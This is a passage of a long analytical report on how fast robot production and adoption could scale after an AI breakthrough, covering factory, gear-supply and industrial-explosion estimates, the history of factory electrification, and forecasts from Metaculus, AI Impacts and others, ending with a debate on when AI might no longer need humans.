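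Optimists expect AI to reduce the amount of physical testing by learning more from each trial and moving most trials into simulation. They also expect it to avoid the hardest hardware problems by redesigning the work. Sceptics do not think simulation can replace most real trials, and many also doubt that existing robot bodies are good enough for most jobs.

Experiments so far support the optimists about software for existing robots. Agents have completed the whole cycle in hours, and better feedback has doubled the success rate. There is much less evidence for rapid improvement in hands, motors or touch sensors. The gorilla robot used motors that people had already developed, and the researchers still had to fix its design before they could build it.

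## How fast robots could be built and put to work

If someone released software tomorrow that let robots do most manual work, owners could install it on every suitable robot within days, but there are too few robots for this to change the economy much. Companies would have to build millions more, and employers would have to fit them into their workplaces. Premise 6 of the combined argument, that production and adoption will follow quickly, depends on how long these two steps would take.

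### What factories make now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 22 April 2026) estimates how quickly factories could increase robot production after a hypothetical breakthrough of this kind. It starts from 2025 output and assumes that people, not superintelligent AI, manage the expansion.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
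| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend in humanoid production, because doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and because few buyers want humanoids for ordinary work. They consider quadrupeds a better guide, since companies buy them for inspection and security. Chinese makers now sell a basic quadruped for about $1,600 and have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

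Humanoid output has grown since then. Counterpoint Research estimates that companies shipped roughly 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, a rate of a little over 40,000 a year.

Prices have fallen quickly too. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell 72% from 2023 to 2025, or about 47% a year. Part of the fall probably reflects a change of product, since in 2024 the company introduced the G1, which is only about 1.3 metres tall. The G1 now lists at $13,500, and 1X's household humanoid, NEO, at $20,000. If a $20,000 robot could fully replace a worker who earns $20 an hour, it would pay for itself in about six months, before repairs and electricity. The price is already low enough for many jobs, but robots can't yet do those jobs reliably.

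### What happens when demand jumps

A robot that could do most manual work would face almost unlimited demand. Denain and Rivière looked for past cases where a sudden need forced manufacturers to make far more of a complex product, and in each case compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
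| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They treat a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 as typical. Output of quadruped robots currently grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A similar shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months. Their own estimate of the doubling time is five to eight months, or 10 to 16 months for mature products such as robot arms and drones.

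The range leaves out rubber at one end and drones at the other, so the true uncertainty is larger. Denain and Rivière can't tell whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than tanks, so companies would invest more. But wartime governments could order car factories to make weapons, a power robot companies lack. Even with that power and plenty of public money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

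### From 40,000 a year to 100 million

Annual output of 100 million humanoids would slightly exceed the world's current output of motor vehicles. To reach it from 40,000, output has to grow 2,500-fold. If it grows by the same factor g every year, this takes

log 2,500 / log g

years.

| Growth in output | Years to 100 million | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 22.6 | Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars |
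| Doubles every year | 11.3 | Soviet tanks in wartime |
| Doubles every ten months | 9.4 | Quadruped robots, 2022–2025 |
| Triples every year | 7.1 | US fighter planes in wartime |
| Doubles every six months | 5.6 | Humanoids, 2022–2025; US tanks and rubber in wartime |

The precedents in the first row, from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), are the only ones in the table that lasted many years and reached a very large scale. The faster rates have all occurred, but only for a few years or at low volumes. US fighter production, for example, almost tripled each year while the war created demand, then collapsed. It would be unprecedented for a company to triple its output seven years in a row and end up making more humanoids than the world makes cars.

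Eleven years is therefore a fast forecast by historical standards. A forecast of less than six years assumes that humanoid makers can keep growing as fast as a tiny industry while expanding 2,500-fold. That might happen if robots did much of the work, an option no earlier industry had.

### Building the factories

A car plant is a reasonable guide to how long a humanoid factory would take to build, because the assembly work is similar. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière estimate that a company with unlimited money could open a robot factory in China in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, so it would usually be faster than building a new one there.

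Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space humanoids need using RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it could really make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the number of cars that car factories make per square foot. Ten million humanoids a year would then require about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

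These figures depend on a target that RoboFab is far from reaching. It currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that output per square foot, the same 10 million robots would need 13 to 42 times as much space. Staffing could also be higher. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 for 110 million square feet. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot, which seems likely. Even 800,000 workers would be manageable for an industry of that size, since the world's car makers already employ several million people.

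### The shortage of gears

Manufacturers already make enough of most of the parts the factories would also need, including 7 billion cameras a year. But the factories would run short of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them.

Each year the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, the type suited to heavily loaded joints such as thighs. The low- to medium-priced humanoid in the study uses six, so current output is enough for at most 500,000 of these robots a year. The table gives the same calculation for other parts.

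| Part | Humanoids per year | Quadrupeds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 | not limiting |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | not limiting |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

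These limits are theoretical, because they assume that robot makers get every part. But output can grow. Reducers need only micrometre precision, while computer chips need nanometre precision, and factories can make reducers without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to rise at least fourfold by 2030, and think a 10- to 30-fold rise is plausible after a jump in demand, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

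Better hands would reduce this number. If most companies adopted hands as complex as Tesla's latest, each humanoid could need at least three times as many reducers, and the same supply would be enough for only about 2 to 5 million humanoids. Warehouses and simple factory jobs don't need such hands, so companies could make basic humanoids in large numbers first. But a robot that can replace a person at every manual task, including work done by feel, would probably be among the slowest to mass-produce.

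### Output at the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. They assume that factories by then make about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. Companies spend most of 2028 building new capacity, which leaves about two years of rapid growth. The table gives the annual production rate they expect by the end of 2030.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near the limit |
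|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production can grow sooner because small workshops can make drones. Ukraine reached more than 2 million a year without starting from conventional factories. Based on the historical cases alone, output of wheeled robots could reach 150 to 600 million a year. The study gives no 2030 figure for robotic arms, but if output doubled every 10 to 16 months after the shock, it would rise from under 700,000 to between 3 and 8 million.

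The historical cases alone suggested production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. Accounting for factories and gears cuts that estimate by about half or more. Even the lower end of the plausible range would be at least 300 times the output of 2025, which would still be a sudden advance in production. The advance in adoption would be much smaller. If 10 million humanoids each worked 140 hours a week at human speed, they would do as much work as 35 million full-time workers, or about 1% of the world's workforce.

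### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the possibility that robots will help build more robots, because they expect it to matter only after companies have deployed many capable ones. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined this possibility in May 2025, in what they call a rough research note. They describe an "industrial explosion" in which physical production grows faster and faster in three stages.

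**AI-directed human labour** comes first because it needs no new robots. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI watches what they do, gives advice and coordinates whole projects. Forethought estimates that this makes individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. If the number of manual workers also doubled as AI replaced people in offices, output would rise by a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

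This estimate is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the benefit twice. One reader also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because many office workers would rather live on benefits than take manual jobs.

**Autonomous robot factories** then replace the human workers. The machines in many factories make parts for one another, so together they can produce everything they need without any single robot having to copy itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take.

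One way to estimate how fast factories could double is to compare the value they produce with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Continuous reinvestment would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years. The estimate also assumes that better management by AI would make production two to four times faster, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

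The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so it would earn back a cost of $100,000 in five months. But robots would also have to build new factories, and building them in a hurry is expensive. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour for the office work might then halve it.

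The authors put less weight on this second method. They give a doubling time of about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix, so the estimate is imprecise. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

**Nanotechnology** is the last stage. Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones, and Forethought concludes that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so replication that fast is physically possible, but nobody knows how to design a fruit-fly-sized machine that could help rebuild an economy.

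Growth speeds up because robots become cheaper to make as factories gain experience. One estimate, based on other industries, is that the stock of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5, and the three after that take 0.75. The total never exceeds 6 years, however many doublings there are. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, the limit is 10 years. Growth would reach physical limits before then, but this acceleration is why it has been called an explosion.

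### Why physical growth would lag behind AI

Forethought expects this process to start later than rapid growth in AI's cognitive ability, because physical work is harder to automate than AI research. AI research involves a fairly narrow range of tasks, researchers already record much of how they work, and the tasks don't require contact with the physical world.

The authors also expect it to be slower, at least at first. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. Each round of improvement also takes longer. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as the model is trained, but it would need years to build the first million units of a perfect humanoid.

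This conflicts with premise 5, which is that all the capabilities arrive together. AI might be able to do nearly all cognitive work for years before robots could do most physical work. The industrial explosion could still be sudden once it began, but it would be a separate event.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has made a more detailed estimate. The first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), calculates how fast the US economy could grow if machines did all the work and production methods stayed the same. He uses government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, rather than looking at robots alone.

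In a closed economy that consumes nothing, all output goes to one of three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × equipment needed.

Here g is the growth rate, and the equation has to hold for every industry at once. Suppose an economy has a single industry, where each dollar of yearly output requires a dollar's worth of equipment, wears out 10 cents of that equipment and uses up 40 cents of materials. That leaves 50 cents for additional equipment, so g is 0.5 and the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years. Binder then adds other costs one at a time.

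| Costs included | Doubling time, factories used as now | Doubling time, factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on growth in this model. Binder assumes that a humanoid costs $30,000 to make. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy would double in just over two years, before later adjustments to the estimate. Consumption makes the largest difference, because output that people consume can't be used to build new factories.

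In an economy built for this kind of growth, machinery would account for 17% of output, compared with 1% today. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how long the change would take if people kept consuming as much as they do now. Energy production, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, first doubles after about four years in his model, then doubles again in roughly half that time. There are more than 20 million robots by the fourth year, which Binder considers broadly comparable with the forecast by Denain and Rivière.

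A simpler version of the model shows that the explosion could start small. Suppose investors put a fraction f of GDP each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the economy needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

ln(1 + g × k / f) / g

years. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, an investment of 13% of GDP doubles output in 4.5 years, and an investment of just 0.1% doubles it in 12.5. Binder gives similar figures, about five and twelve years.

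### Faster methods

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that automated firms can switch to better production methods, whether current or abandoned. They wouldn't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. They could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because a machine that lasts 30 years ties up resources that could have produced more machines. They could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1940s steel mill, which needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment for each ton of steel. That is an advantage when labour is nearly free. Binder estimates that the economy could then double in four to eight months.

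Delays become more important at this speed. If capital would grow at a rate a without delays, and new equipment takes L years to come into use, the growth rate is the value of g that satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

With *a* at 2 and no construction delay, the economy doubles in about four months. A half-year delay raises the doubling time to more than seven months. Even large improvements in the machines then have a limited effect, because everyone is waiting for construction to finish.

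One reader thought that much smaller machines could double in number in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. He acknowledged that ovens, electric motors and anything that depends on the spread of heat are exceptions.

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers more advanced technology for supplying energy. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. Large solar installations now take about a year to do this, partly because engineers design them to last 25 years. Binder sketches a system of thin panels, cables and batteries that lasts only one year. He estimates that the energy supply could then double every ten days to a month, counting the factories that make the system.

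This is the most speculative part of the series. The design uses a type of solar cell that companies have not yet mass-produced, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. He also accepts that complicated products such as robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does.

### Objections to the calculation

Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected chips to be the main obstacle. One doubted that extra spending could double the output of the most advanced chips every year, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that his tables might not show a bottleneck within a larger industry.

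That is a serious concession, because a table that measures industries in dollars can't show that one missing machine can hold up a whole factory. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, produces only about 65 of them a year and needs 12 to 18 months to deliver one. Even if AI took over all the engineering and planning, ASML's specialised suppliers would still have limited capacity. The size of the problem depends on how much computing each robot needs, and the plausible range of the estimate Binder uses spans four orders of magnitude.

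Another reader asked who would buy all the output. As long as people remain in control, he argued, the economy can't grow faster than their desire for goods, and nobody wants a new car every other day. Others replied that countries might keep investing to win an arms race. Binder makes a similar point with two countries of equal size whose economies can grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

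The objection is strong against an economy that doubles every month for years, because only governments or companies in a race would want that much growth. It is much weaker against the first few doublings, since raising the world's average income to the American level would alone take two or three doublings.

A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes complete automation from the start. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he says they may be right. Economists and optimists may agree about most of the arithmetic. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did the research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, growth explodes only after the last weak links, the unautomated tasks that limit output, are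 gone. The economy Binder describes would have fewer weak links because it would depend mainly on heavy industry, but robots are still far from running even those industries.

### What happened when factories got electricity

The argument for slow adoption applies however many robots companies can make. Its best-known example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920.

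A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use cheaper single-storey buildings.

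Those changes took decades because few owners wanted to replace factories that still made money. Engineers and architects also had to learn to design the new factories, and electricity had to become cheaper. The benefits then arrived quickly. David found that the growth in electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which brought great change over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Methods can improve very fast, but people and organisations still have to change how they work, and regulators rightly slow things down where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey from August 2024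 in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If chatbots took time to change office work, robots should take longer. An employee can try a chatbot for free in a minute, but an employer has to buy a robot, make space for it and show that it is safe.

### Robots that fit the old workplace

Optimists reply that a humanoid needs no new factory, because it can use the doors, tools and workbenches that people already use. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid for this reason. Optimists also argue that sufficiently capable AI could manage its own installation by mapping the building, writing the connecting software, training the staff and working out why a robot keeps failing. Employers would then need much less of the expertise that was scarce when factories electrified.

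Both replies have some merit, but factory owners could also replace a steam engine with an electric motor without constructing a new building, and that was the least valuable way to use electric motors. A humanoid at a human workbench might do one person's job in the same way, leaving the rest of the factory as it was. But a reliable robot could save an entire wage, whereas a motor saved only part of the fuel bill, so employers would have a much stronger reason to hurry than factory owners had in 1899.

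Reliability is the difficulty with putting robots into workplaces that have not been adapted for them. A humanoid would have to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, where current robots perform worst. AI could cut the time needed to plan an installation from months to days, but insurers would still need evidence from real use before accepting robots near the public.

These delays matter less to a company that makes robots and uses them in its own factories. It doesn't have to persuade customers, and it can design each new plant for machines. An industrial explosion could therefore start in a few companies while hospitals, builders and households hardly changed. Those companies would still need land, power and reducers from suppliers. If they attracted only 0.1% of GDP in investment each year, they would take about twelve years to double the economy's output.

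## How forecasters have treated combined breakthroughs

Binder, Denain and Rivière each assume a breakthrough and calculate what would follow. Other forecasters have tried to predict when the breakthrough will happen, and their answers range from next year to the next century. Their answers differ because they disagree about robots, and also because they were answering different questions. In some questions, a system counts as generally intelligent if it can converse and pass exams, while in others it must also be able to do physical work.

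### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events, and it combines the forecasts into a median. Only one of its two questions about general AI requires a robot.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) can be resolved without a robot. It was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) adds a robot to the requirements, and Manifold, a rival forecasting site, has a question with the same title and criteria copied from it.

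| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | Beat 75% of students on SAT mathematics, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
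| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions |

In both cases one system has to do everything. A developer can't combine four separate programs, because the system must be able to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing as it plays or builds.

Building the model car takes a lot of dexterity but little reliability, since one successful demonstration is enough. Suppose the kit takes 200 steps and the robot can't recover from mistakes. It would need to succeed at 98.9% of steps to have a 10% chance of finishing the car. If its developer tried ten kits, there would be a 65% chance of at least one success to publish. A factory couldn't stay in business if it ruined nine kits in ten, so a forecast of when a robot will first build the car gives little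 idea of when the robot would be useful.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (median) | General AI (median) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

Between July and October 2026, the median forecast for the question with the robot moved about two years earlier, while the median for the question without it moved one year earlier. GPT-6 Astra, which could control robot arms, came out during that period, which may explain the larger shift. But a lot else happened in AI in those months, and the medians don't show why forecasters changed their estimates.

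The gap doesn't isolate how long robotics will lag behind software, because the question with the robot also has a longer Turing test and harder exams. Leading models could probably pass the exams already, so the Turing test and the model car task presumably account for most of the gap, but there is no way to tell from the medians how much each contributes. To find out, Metaculus would have to ask the same question without the model car task.

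The forecast dates have also shifted widely. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for the weaker question, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. January 2026 passed without any system meeting the criteria, and by July the median was again more than two years away. The criteria may explain part of the delay. A company that trains on most of the public web would find it hard to prove that its model had seen fewer than ten SAT papers, and few companies still care about the 1980s video game that the system must play.

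By late October, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 25% chance that the first weakly general AI had already been publicly described by 23 September 2026. The question resolves to the date of that first description, even if the judges decide later that the system qualifies, so forecasters could still assign probability to dates that had passed.

On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how long superintelligent AI will take to follow weakly general AI. Their median estimate is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the system that can build a model car. Adding medians is only a rough guide, particularly as 357 people answered one question and about 1,900 the other. Still, the result suggests that many forecasters would not be surprised to see superhuman intelligence before a robot with good hands. That order would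 contradict premise 5, under which all the capabilities arrive together.

The site's forecasters also don't expect an industrial explosion soon afterwards. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, a rate that would double output in almost ten years. In Binder's model, the economy doubles in three years even when people keep consuming. The forecasters expect a large effect on jobs, with about 40% of the US population employed, compared with about 60% now. Only 35 people answered the question about growth and 28 the one about employment, so neither figure deserves much weight.

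### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers who have published AI papers about the same issue in two ways. Its *FAQ* says it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Some participants estimate when high-level machine intelligence will be possible, defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when full automation of labour will be possible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

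The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The earlier dates for full automation come from Manifold's *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*. Each date is the year by which respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of the event happening.

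| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Taken literally, these answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Adoption can't explain the difference, because both definitions concern what machines could do, not what employers have bought.

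The forecasts may differ because the two wordings bring different work to mind. An AI researcher who reads "every task" may think of proofs, essays and code, while "every occupation" may suggest nurses and electricians. The question about full automation also follows questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and about which job will be among the last to be automated. Those questions would remind respondents of the physical obstacles. Different people answer the two questions, so no respondent has to reconcile the contradictory forecasts.

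If this explanation is right, the 56 years are partly an estimate of how far robots lag behind software. But respondents might also be thinking of jobs that people may want humans to do, such as priest, judge or professional athlete. According to Portfolio, even the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to wording. It describes the first definition as covering most professions at the level of a typical human, which would make the gap easier to understand, but AI Impacts' actual definition is much stricter.

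The gap in years has nearly halved since 2022, but full automation has stayed about four times as far away as high-level machine intelligence, as the last column shows. The ratio is similar for the dates by which respondents saw a 10% chance of each. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, those dates were 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation, or 4 and 14 years away. Researchers now expect both sooner, but they do not consider the physical part, or whatever else separates the two questions, relatively easier than before.

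The very late dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each participant gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose someone in 2024 gave a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 30% within 50. Analysts must extrapolate to find the year when the probability reaches 50%. That year is 2134 if the probability keeps rising by the same number of points each year, but about 2150 if the yearly chance, given that the event hasn't happened yet, stays the same.

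AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate GEN-1, DreamZero and every general model that has controlled a robot arm well, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the evidence from 2026.

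### General intelligence without a body

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, counts AI as general when it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This includes law and accounting but not plumbing.

In April and May 2026, the institute's expert panel gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, is 2047. The experts' implied chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

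This panel's date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for machines that do every task, and much later than the 2030 that Metaculus gives for a system that can build a model car, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. Who is asked and how well a system must perform each skill evidently affect these forecasts at least as much as whether they involve a robot. It is therefore safer to compare questions answered by the same group, such as the two on Metaculus, than to compare across groups.

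*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. One question gave several descriptions of AI in 2030, including a rapid-progress scenario that combined several advances, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each one as the closest match when the time came. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

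The 23% figure is the share of the panel that experts expect to choose rapid progress as the closest description, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert might be certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, or might think there was a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected the wording of its report after a reader pointed this out. The figure also can't show whether the experts expect several advances together, because panellists can choose a description even if some of its details haven't come true. If language models had advanced quickly while robots still struggled with laundry, some panellists might still choose rapid progress.

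Experts on the panel disagree widely even about purely intellectual milestones. When the institute asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Forecasts that multiply several such probabilities can differ greatly between experts.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts took a different approach and asked how often technology has advanced suddenly in the past. It examined nearly 40 technological trends and found ten events that each produced more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first atomic bombs did this for the energy released by a given weight of explosive, and the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, did it for the size of ships.

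These two jumps had different causes. The bomb used a newly discovered physical process that was far more powerful than any chemical reaction. The *Great Eastern* combined known methods on a scale nobody had tried, but it lost money as a passenger ship. So even if combining technologies produces an enormous jump in one measure, the result may not be useful to its owners.

Ten jumps in about 40 trends might suggest odds of one in four, but the researchers looked at many of the trends because someone had suggested that they contained a jump. Suppose that only 5% of all trends contain one, but a trend that does is seven times as likely to come to the researchers' attention. The share in their sample would then be

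(0.05 × 7) / (0.05 × 7 + 0.95) = 27%.

A sample like theirs is therefore compatible with jumps being rare. Many of the trends also cover centuries, which makes a jump in any particular decade rarer still. Each event concerns a single measure, whereas a machine that can do most work would have to reach a useful level on several.

Language models have also improved less abruptly than people often assume. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks, while in a rising tide it improves steadily across most tasks at once. They found little evidence of crashing waves in over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from US occupational data.

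For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and over 70% by summer 2025. The failure rate fell by about a quarter in those 15 months. If that pace continued, it would halve about every three years, and models would succeed about 90% of the time in 2030. This is within the 88% to 97% that Mertens and colleagues project for most text-based tasks.

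None of these tasks involved a robot. Astra's jump at putting a block in a bowl looks much more like a crashing wave, although its other gains were smaller. The two results are compatible, because thousands of jumps at different times can add up to a smooth average. An employer who needs one job done would still experience the change as sudden.

### When AI could do without people

The most demanding milestone in this debate is self-sufficient AI, a term from Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It means AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to maintain themselves and keep growing if every person died. They would have to dig up quartz, turn it into chips, repair the machines that did this and build more of them.

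In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks humanoids have adequate bodies but inadequate AI, and believes the same was once true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. He doubts that robot hands can match human touch and precision, and he is equally concerned about energy use, durability and repair costs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery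 and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades.

Lee's favourite example is a much simpler robot. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a combination of repairs, the staff needed to look after the robots and thin profits. He doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough.

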